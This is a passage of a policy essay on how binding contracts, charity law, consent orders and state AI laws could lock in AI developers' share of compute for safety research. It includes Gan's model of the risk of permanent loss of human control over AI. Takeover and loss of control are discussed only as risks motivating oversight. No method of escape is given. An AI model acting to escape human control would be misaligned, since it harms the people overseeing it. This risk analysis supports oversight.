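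In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Cohen still told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the dispute was about the company's "heart and soul."

The agreement kept a separate board in place for more than twenty years, and the company went on taking political positions that many multinationals would avoid. Ben & Jerry's also used its right to sue twice and got a settlement the first time. But the board could not stop Unilever from selling a business, or a new owner from changing the rules for directors before a court had decided whether the change was allowed.

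The contract's wording was part of the trouble. Unilever could reasonably argue that selling the Israeli business was a financial decision, and the board could reasonably argue that it was part of the social mission. A numeric safety share would leave less to argue about. The funding dispute is more worrying for a safety contract, because the owner withheld money despite a clear formula. A developer should deposit the payment with a third party before any dispute begins, because the party holding the money can wait for the courts more easily than the party that needs it.

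### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed. The share given away would rise with profits, measured as a percentage of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

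World output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures reported by Mint. A company with annual profits of $100 billion would therefore owe nothing. A company with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $175 billion, made up of about $11 billion on profits between $118 billion and $1.18 trillion and $164 billion on the rest.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American directors could lawfully sign such a contract because courts give them wide freedom over corporate donations. The clause would cost little at first, since few companies would expect to reach the threshold, but it could immediately improve relations with employees, governments and the public. Signing while the promise is still cheap is a sensible answer to time inconsistency, since a later board could not withdraw just because the promise had become expensive.

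The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because a company earning more than 1 percent of world output could hire the best lawyers, lobby to change the law or threaten to move abroad. It could also spend the money before it became profit, or shift profits to a company outside the contract. Accounting profit is also an unreliable measure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of a non-cash charge caused by an increase in its own value. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered the objection that investors would move their money to companies that had not signed, but they thought the effect would be limited while large profits remained unlikely.

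A safety share avoids some of these problems. Compute is harder to hide than profit, and an auditor could check it from the first quarter, long before the company became powerful enough to ignore a court. But the share costs money from the first quarter, so leaders will need a better reason to sign than they would if payment were only a distant possibility.

### A take-or-pay contract for safety

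A contract between a developer and an independent safety institute could combine these features.

> For seven years, the developer will use at least 5 percent of its total compute each quarter as safety compute, as measured by an independent auditor. In return, the institute will test the developer's models and share its findings. If the developer falls short, it will pay the institute for the missing compute at a rate based on its average revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers. Before each quarter, it will deposit with an independent bank enough to cover what it would owe if it provided no safety compute. The bank will return the deposit if the auditor confirms compliance and will otherwise pay the institute what it is due. Three named universities may also enforce this contract, at the developer's expense, and may seek an order requiring performance. No change or waiver is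 valid without the consent of the institute and two of the universities, none of which may accept payment for consenting. The contract binds any buyer or successor of the developer and renews each year unless the developer gives three years' notice.

The developer buys testing from the institute and can pay instead of running the compute, so this looks much more like a commercial contract than an attempt to take away a board's powers. Anthropic could afford the deposit. At its spending in the first half of 2026, 5 percent of a quarter's compute cost about $224 million, and the deposit would have been about $1.5 billion. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal.

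Suppose the developer wants to use a whole quarter's safety compute for a launch and offers the institute $500 million for a waiver. The institute would be tempted to sell the kind of release that Schelling warned about. The sale might be good for safety, because $500 million could pay for more research elsewhere than the lost compute would have supported, but the institute would be judging a proposal that more than doubled the funding for its own work. The ban on payment removes that temptation, and the universities would have to agree that the waiver was justified for some other reason.

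The institute could also abuse its position by demanding control over the developer's research plans in exchange for a waiver if the developer were short of cash and needed relief within days. The payment ban would not prevent this because it covers only money. The contract could let an arbitrator approve a short suspension when the developer might otherwise go bankrupt, and require the developer to make up the missing compute later.

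The institute's silence is harder to deal with than a formal waiver. The institute needs access to the developer's newest models, and its researchers may hope to work for the developer one day, so it might accept a generous definition of safety research without signing anything. The universities could object, but only if they saw the auditor's report, so the auditor should send it to them directly. At least one university should have no grants from the developer, because those that do might stay silent to protect them.

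The developer could still take the chips and forfeit the $1.5 billion deposit. If a launch were worth $5 billion, losing the deposit would not stop the developer. But the institute would then have $1.5 billion for research, which is much better than what Leike's team got, and the universities could ask a court to make the developer restore the compute.

The three-year notice period protects the contract from a new chief executive who waits for it to expire. If she took over in 2035, after the first seven years had passed, and gave notice on her first day, the developer would still owe the safety share until 2038.

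## Commitments enforced by regulators, courts and statutes

A developer can decline to sign a contract like that or let it run out, but a public enforcer, such as an attorney general or a regulator, doesn't need the company's signature. If a duty comes from a statute or a court order, neither the board nor the stockholders can repeal it by a vote. Officials also can't personally take payment for releasing the company, so they are less likely to sell the release, as Schelling worried, though a company can still lobby them or settle cheaply.

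Some public duties apply to one company and others to a whole industry. Officials can set more detailed duties for a single company, but usually only when the company needs something from them or may have broken the law.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, because the nonprofit that controls OpenAI is a Delaware charity based in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that idea after Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened. Bonta then told Fortune (2025) that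 his office would not oppose the revised plan in court.

Both states secured the charter rule described earlier, under which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. California's version, in a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), also covers all decisions the Safety and Security Committee makes in that role. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, calls the rule a critical foundational requirement.

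The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as the directors. So if a new chief executive halved safety compute and the board learned of it, the chair would too. The committee could argue that the cut needed its approval, but its authority covers safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and the chief executive could again call the cut a budget decision.

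Paragraph 13 comes closest to a commitment of resources. The company must give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably requires to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The paragraph doesn't mention compute, but "resources" probably includes it. If so, the OpenAI Foundation could set up its own safety laboratory and require the company to supply the chips.

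The Foundation would have to choose to request chips, however, and its board overlapped heavily with the company's. The memorandum required that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Two independent directors could propose the request, but the others could outvote them.

California also has a right to information about some changes.

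| Change at OpenAI | What California must receive |
|---|---|
| A change in who controls the company | 21 days' written notice |
| A change to the mission in the company's charter | 21 days' written notice |
| A reduction in the Foundation's power to appoint directors | 21 days' written notice |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days' written notice |
| A material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
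| A material change to the committee's approval contract | A prompt copy |
| A cut in safety compute | Nothing specific |

For the first four changes, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but he has no veto. If he objects, he must use the 21 days to negotiate or go to court. He is more likely to hear about a cut in safety compute at the quarterly meetings that senior OpenAI executives must be available for. OpenAI must also give his office timely information about its operations, so he could ask for the audited safety share each quarter without amending the agreement.

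The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI can't terminate it without the other party's written consent, so new directors inherit it. The parties agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes, but specified no fine or other penalty. The attorney general would have to ask the court to order compliance, or rely on his general powers over charities. Delaware's announcement doesn't mention a duration or a penalty, and promises Jennings's office only advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

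Some critics expect little from these measures. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates were concerned about the agreement. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He has a point about the past, but the agreements give an outside official grounds to ask why the nonprofit isn't using its powers.

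Neither state's published terms require OpenAI to devote a set share of its spending or compute to safety. The two attorneys general could have asked for this while OpenAI still needed their approval. They would now have to wait until OpenAI needs something else from them, or persuade a judge that the existing terms require more spending. They had no similar leverage over Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

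### Founding promises and Musk v. OpenAI

Donors to a charity can sometimes enforce the purpose of their gifts. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued, claiming that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

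The case depended heavily on whether the gifts had created a charitable trust. In an early ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the balance would favor Musk if they had created one (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, is useful to anyone who wants to give an AI developer money for safety research.

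Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust. California's highest court held in 1964 that trustees as well as the attorney general could sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. Later California decisions allowed donors to sue too. Gonzalez Rogers also held that Musk could sue even though his money had passed through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds.

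The next issue was whether the gifts had a specific purpose. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift "to support medical research" does. By the same reasoning, a gift to an AI charity to support safety research would probably create a trust, while one made only because the donor admired the charity's caution would not. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts came with no conditions. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

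A jury in Oakland heard three weeks of evidence and decided against Musk on May 18, 2026, in less than two hours. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, not whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission (University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026).

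The case therefore left open whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding, and the January order, from one trial judge, doesn't bind other judges. But the result shows how hard it is to challenge a promise that a company abandons gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed by degrees and that he could not have known the full extent until 2023, but the jury found that he knew enough by 2021. A donor who watched a safety share fall from 20 percent to 18, then 15, then 10 would face the same difficulty. A judge might think the first drop too trivial to sue over, but by the time the loss was serious, it might be too late to sue. A written floor and an audited quarterly figure would at least establish the date of the first breach.

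Gonzalez Rogers relied on an older case involving a better-designed gift. A foundation had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the terms. When the university didn't appoint anyone qualified, a court let the foundation sue. A donor could fund safety research at an AI charity on similar terms, with the money going to a university if the charity broke them. The university would then have its own reason to watch the charity.

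Like a charter floor, such terms should also cover related companies. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and nearly all the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed there. Conditions that bound only the nonprofit would therefore have protected little.

### Twenty years under a consent order

A regulator that accuses a company of breaking the law can settle the case with a consent order, in which the company accepts continuing duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has long used these orders against technology companies, often with 20-year terms.

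Facebook accepted a consent order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a stricter order. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the new order runs until 2040. It binds the company and its successors regardless of who the chief executive or directors are.

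The order requires a privacy program overseen by a committee of independent directors and run by compliance officers whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The chief executive and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the program complies, and any of them could face civil or criminal penalties for certifying falsely. An outside assessor examines the program every two years and reports to the directors' committee each quarter. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and can't rely mainly on what managers say.

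The FTC added the rule on evidence after problems with the first order. In 2017 Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The report covered the period in which Facebook learned that the data of millions of users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. An auditor of a safety share could make the same mistake by accepting management's list of safety projects without checking the job logs.

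Evidence on the newer order is mixed. Meta, formerly Facebook, says it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy by early 2025, which suggests an order can lead to heavy spending without setting an amount. But in 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied, citing gaps and weaknesses the assessor had found in its privacy program. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the FTC's power to change the order.

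Meta has had the same chief executive throughout, so Twitter is a better test of whether an order restrains a successor. Twitter was already under a privacy and security order when Musk bought it in October 2022. He replaced its leaders and dismissed much of its staff, but the order stayed in force, and in 2023 a federal judge refused the company's request to end it. In 2024 the FTC's chair wrote that Musk had told staff to give outside journalists a level of access to company systems that would have violated the order, and that longtime security employees had prevented it. Those employees could object that the company would be violating a legal order, not just its former owners' policy.

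An FTC order on AI safety could require a minimum share of resources for safety, an FTC-approved assessor and personal certificates from the chief executive. But the FTC would generally first have to show that a practice was unfair, or that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was aimed more at researchers than at people choosing a chatbot, so the FTC might have struggled to show that customers relied on it.

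### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, even if they have committed no earlier offense. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

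A developer could therefore make its commitment to safety compute legally enforceable by writing it into its framework. Suppose the framework promises safety work 5 percent of total compute each quarter, and a new chief executive cuts the share to 2 percent without changing the text. The attorney general could sue. But if a court counted each quarter as one violation, the law's maximum of $1 million per violation would limit the fines to $4 million a year, while the chips taken from safety work could bring in hundreds of millions.

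She could also avoid the fines by amending the framework first. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days afterward. A month is ample time to move the chips to a training run. The law did not prevent Anthropic from removing its commitment to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

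SB 53 still makes an undisclosed cut to safety spending or compute riskier. It bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and lets them sue over retaliation. Such an employee could report a missed quarterly figure to the attorney general.

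New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated the amounts down before signing. Illinois's SB 315 similarly holds developers to their published frameworks.

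These laws would protect a safety share better if they made reductions harder than other changes. A legislature could let developers raise the share immediately but require 180 days' public notice before they lowered it. A successor could still cut the share, but the safety team would keep its chips during the notice period while regulators, employees and customers examined the reasons for the cut.

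### Duties to provide enough resources

None of the three state laws sets a minimum for safety spending. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a general duty to provide resources for safety. Its safety and security chapter requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources (staff, money, information and compute) to the people responsible for managing serious risks.

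The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that left the code would still have that duty. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this in some other way.

The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 equaled that of the first, 3 percent of its 2026 revenue would be about $980 million, still less than the roughly $2.4 billion a year that halving its safety compute could bring in. But the Commission can also require a company to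 restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which few companies could treat as an ordinary business expense.

The word "appropriate" makes the measure hard to enforce. If a company cut its safety share from 6 percent to 3 percent, the Commission would have to show that 3 percent was too little for the risks the company's models posed. The company would have its own experts and more information than the Commission. The measure also covers risk management generally, including tests and security, so a company could meet it while ending research on dangers several years away.

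An earlier international pledge has the same weakness and carries no penalty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their safety commitments. OpenAI signed the same month it disbanded its Superalignment team. The company could argue that disbanding the team was consistent with the pledge, which didn't define "sufficient" and concerned managing the risks of its models rather than long-term research.

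No jurisdiction appears to require AI developers to devote a fixed percentage of their money or compute to safety, though some people have proposed it. Legislatures have imposed such requirements in other fields. In the United States, health insurers must spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, or refund the difference to their customers. India requires large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average recent profits on social causes.

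The insurance rule is close to self-executing, because an insurer that misses the percentage owes a refund without anyone having to prove harm. It has also led some insurers to relabel general overhead as quality improvement, and the federal government tightened the definition in 2022. Legislators writing a safety share for AI companies should expect similar relabelling and give a regulator the power to update the definitions.

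### Misleading statements and changed plans

A company with no legal duty to devote a set share of its spending or compute to safety can still be liable for what it says about that share. Under American securities law, it may have to compensate investors for a materially false or misleading statement. If the false statement was in the registration documents for a public offering, people who bought stock in that offering don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

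Securities fraud law mainly applies to false statements of fact. Suppose a newly listed company tells investors that it devotes 10 percent of its compute to safety when the real figure is 4 percent. If the truth comes out and the share price falls, investors have a plausible claim. If the figure really was 10 percent and a new chief executive cuts it to 4 percent a year later, they usually don't, because the original statement was true and most courts don't treat an honest plan as a guarantee that it will never change.

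A promise about the future can be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it. Gonzalez Rogers applied this rule in Musk's case. In 2017 Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, while Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they converted the company three months later, "then it was a lie". She thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive, though the jury never reached that issue. Few plaintiffs will find such candid notes. It is also particularly hard to accuse successors of this kind of fraud, because they didn't make the promise and their predecessors may have meant to keep it.

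In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue a company under the main antifraud rule for an omission unless it made one of the company's statements misleading. A company that has never published its safety share can therefore usually cut it without telling anyone, while one that publishes the figure every quarter has to report the cut or risk liability. These rules put the more open company at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to make the disclosure mandatory.

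A vague warning doesn't always protect a company. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it already knew that some had been. A company that warned investors it "may" reduce safety research after it had already done so could face a similar charge.

Consumer law works similarly, since the FTC and state attorneys general can act against deceptive advertising. But in both fields the remedy is usually money for investors or customers, or an order to stop making the claim. A company could comply with such an order by deleting the claim from its website, without giving its safety team the promised compute.

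### The White House accord and political reversal

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. These measures resemble the main parts of the Facebook order, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

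A new chief executive who ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not the fine or court order she would risk by ignoring an FTC order on the same subjects. If the companies copied the accord's terms into the frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce those terms until the companies amended the frameworks.

Public enforcement is also vulnerable to changes of leadership, because a new administration can undo earlier orders. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. That July, his administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December, the FTC cancelled a year-old consent order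 against Rytr, an AI writing service, that was meant to last 20 years. An order requiring a safety share would be a likely target for similar action if a later administration thought the country was falling behind in AI.

State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a weaker national law. OpenAI's agreement with California would be easier to undo than either law, because that would take only the consent of OpenAI and the attorney general, an elected official. A future attorney general who wanted good relations with one of the state's largest companies could agree to end it without a vote in the legislature.

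Even if the rules stay the same, officials can stop enforcing them. Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, so a developer that violates its framework pays no fine if the attorney general doesn't act. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting universities or employees sue when the attorney general declines to. A developer that wants its promise to survive a change of government could also put the same safety share in a contract with an independent institute, since a new attorney general could not waive the institute's rights.

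## Fixed shares, triggered increases and room to adjust

The harder a safety share is to waive, the more important it is to set it at the right size. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety, AI Futures Project suggests a quarter of a company's compute, and Anthropic seems to use about 4 percent of its compute. These figures have different bases and cover different kinds of work, but the range is still wide, and nobody has measured how much another percentage point of compute would reduce risk.

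Good projects may run out, which is another reason to leave the decision to future leaders. If a safety team has enough ideas to use 8 percent of the company's compute well, a rule requiring 20 percent will lead to poor experiments or encourage the company to relabel other work as safety. Gan assumes diminishing returns of this sort. In his model, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 20 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 50 percent faster.

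A developer that binds itself may also fall behind a careless rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic moves other companies toward safer practices, partly by winning job candidates who care about them, and that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads. On that view, a safety share that made Anthropic lose its lead would also weaken its influence. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges the strategy not worth that acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

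Today's leaders may also be wrong about what safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the preceding few months had convinced him that companies had to slow their capability work as well as invest in risk prevention. If Anthropic had written a charter a year earlier that relied on safety research alone, it would have locked in a strategy its chief executive now considers incomplete.

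### When leaders use their discretion

These are good reasons to make a rule adjustable, but weaker reasons to let whoever is in charge adjust it at will. Suppose the safety team's chips could earn $100 million in each of three ordinary quarters and $1 billion in the quarter of a big launch. A chief executive who values the team's work at $300 million a quarter will leave the chips alone in the ordinary quarters and take them for the launch, even though other people bear most of the risk. But the safety work is probably worth more than usual at launch, because the company has a new model that nobody understands well.

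The record fits this pattern only loosely. OpenAI turned down its Superalignment team's requests when chips were scarce, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment under competitive pressure, but OpenAI paused its biggest training run when it found how good Astra was at hacking. These cases suggest that a successor's restraint is hard to predict, though three are too few to show how leaders usually behave.

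A minimum share also restricts leaders less than the objections imply, because they can always spend more. It wastes compute only if it is set too high. That suggests making a modest minimum very hard to cut and any commitment above it easier to change.

### Four ways to write the rule

| Rule | What it limits | How a reluctant successor might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share | Safety compute can't fall below a fixed percentage | Relabel other work as safety |
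| Share that rises at triggers | The minimum goes up as models become more capable | Keep the best model out of the tests |
| Cap on capability research | Capability compute can't exceed a fixed percentage | Relabel capability work or move it outside the company |
| Default share with a suspension procedure | Safety compute can't fall below the default except in a declared emergency | Declare emergencies |

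A constant share is the easiest of these to audit, but it may do nothing to slow capability research. A company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers could raise safety to 25 percent by taking all 20 points from customers. AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals address this by adding a minimum share for customers. In the proposals' example, the US government would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.

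Those minimums leave 5 percent for everything else. In the illustrative disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 7 percent of compute is idle, so a company with that much idle compute could not comply even if it stopped capability research, unless the base excluded idle chips. AI Futures Project worked out its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. Under them, the government would change the minimums as it measured how capable the models were becoming.

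A company could write such increases into its own rule in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general approach, in which a developer commits to particular protections if its models reach a particular capability. Most discussion at the time was about voluntary promises, but if-then commitments could also work with other kinds of enforcement. One advantage, as *AI companies commitments* points out, is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what to do if warning signs appear.

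Suppose a charter raises the safety share from 10 to 25 percent when the company's best model scores 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of general capability. The index would give both sides a number to check, but a dangerous model, such as one that was unusually good at hacking, might still score below 180. The company could also keep its strongest model internal and untested, or stop improving its test scores at 179. AI Futures Project suggests including private tests, which are harder to game, and letting outsiders evaluate internal models. The index's publisher might also change how it calculates the scores, so the charter should name the version it uses.

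A single large step would also take 15 percent of the company's compute from other uses just when a new model was ready to sell, which is when leaders would most want to repeal the rule. Anthropic's old pause pledge, as Semafor describes it, had a similar all-or-nothing trigger. A gradual rule would add one percentage point to the safety share for each point on the index between 165 and 180, so leaders would never have to give up the full 15 percent at once.

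In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want thresholds, which would mark the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper proposes waiting for a threshold partly because its authors are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They also want to avoid putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage, which a trigger that binds only one company would do.

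Dean and Larsen take the third approach. In November 2026 they proposed moving compute away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

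Gan's equations provide a rough check on the estimate. In his scenario, cutting capability research from 64 percent of compute, the figure in Dean and Larsen's illustration, to 15 percent would delay the most advanced AI by about nine months. The delay would be between six and seven months if compute affects research speed less than Gan assumes, and nearly twelve if research speed is proportional to compute. A year is therefore plausible but on the high side, though the two calculations don't measure quite the same event.

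A company could obey a cap on capability research without giving safety researchers anything extra. In Dean and Larsen's own example, cutting capability research from 64 to 19 percent raises customers' share by 32 percentage points and the share for research with little effect on capabilities by only 7. Achieving both slower progress and more safety research requires a cap and a minimum share for safety.

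AI Futures Project also suggests two rules that don't fix compute shares. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would limit risk, for example to less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, which could still add up to about 11 percent over a year. The group considers a risk limit the best approach in principle, but because risk assessments are subjective, an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it more easily than a compute share.

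### What early commitment costs in Gan's model

Gan tests what a regulator loses by fixing a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. The model starts with one lab giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, which lasts 18 months at the starting split. Compute doubles every six months.

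Capability research goes faster with more compute, but less than proportionally. If the lab halves its research share, research slows to about 71 percent of its previous pace and finishes 4.1 months late. It would finish 7.5 months late if the lab's supply of chips weren't growing.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later date. If *s* is the share of compute used for safety research, the stock grows each month by

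0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 0.05))

Each 0.69 added to the stock halves the danger from then on. Adding that much takes about eight months at a 5 percent share and a little over five months at 20 percent. The first ½ in the formula represents what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use.

The catastrophe here is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly risk is a factor that depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, multiplied by e^(−*S*), where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The monthly risks add up to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

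The regulator looks for the compute split with the lowest probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no capability milestone can slip by more than 12 months. The best constant split that takes compute only from customers gives safety 14.8 percent of compute and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Giving safety 26 percent until capability is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint, and 5 percent after that, lowers the probability to 52 percent.

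This counts against a share that rises at triggers. Early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, so the model favors starting high and cutting back, while a triggered share starts low and rises when much of the danger may already have passed. The model could be wrong about this. Waiting would make more sense if safety researchers learned much more from stronger models than from weaker ones. In Gan's main case, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period to reverse the result. A cautious drafter could put the triggers well before AI automates coding, so that the share rises before the dangerous period begins.

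Gan then supposes that the regulator must choose a constant split without knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is less productive, knowledge gained from weak models applies poorly to stronger ones, the danger continues after the period ends, or safety work also advances capability. For each possibility, he finds the constant split that a fully informed regulator would choose. Another split's regret is how many percentage points it adds to the probability of catastrophe compared with that one. He picks the split whose largest regret across the 13 possibilities is smallest, a method called minimax regret.

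If customers can use all the compute that capability research frees up at the end, the chosen rule gives safety 14.5 percent. The table shows the rule's results in four of the 13 cases.

| How safety research works | Probability of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With the fixed rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main case | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 0.0 |
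| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regret from committing early is small, at most 0.28 points across all the limits on customer losses that Gan tried. When safety work does advance capability, the regret can reach 5.9 points in the main case. Better models then reach customers sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they gave up, so an informed regulator would require more safety research. The fixed rule therefore requires too little. A company with a minimum share could correct this by spending more, if its leaders wanted to.

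The result is reassuring, but it follows partly from the model's assumptions. The limit on customers' losses is the same in all 13 cases, and more safety compute nearly always helps, so the best choice is usually about as much safety compute as the limit allows. The chosen share is 30.5 percent when the permitted loss is three times as large and 41.5 percent when it is six times as large. Fixing a share has little downside once somebody has decided how much customers should give up, but much of the disagreement is about that decision.

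Low regret doesn't mean low risk, either. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chosen rule has no regret and the probability of catastrophe is still nearly 97 percent. The test also does little to address the other objections to binding. It keeps the same diminishing returns in every case, so it doesn't cover what happens if useful projects run out. It represents rivals only by a deadline and leaves out how they might respond.

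The probabilities are assumptions, and Gan also tried lower ones. With the same constant split, a starting probability of 25 percent falls to 16 percent, and one of 5 percent falls to 3 percent. The ranking of the rules doesn't change, because a lower starting probability reduces the danger by the same factor under every rule.

Other results depend much more on his assumptions. He bases the productivity of safety research on his judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Under that assumption, the best schedule that takes compute from customers leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance would be 58 percent if the pause cut the probability only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause cut it to 30 percent.

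In Gan's main case, taking the extra compute from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research, but this reverses once capability research uses more than 64 percent of all compute. Anthropic may be past that point, although the available figures count free users along with research. The result also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, a rate Gan assumed rather than measured. A safety share can let management choose where the compute comes from, while a cap on capability research settles this in advance.

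### Commitments that depend on rivals

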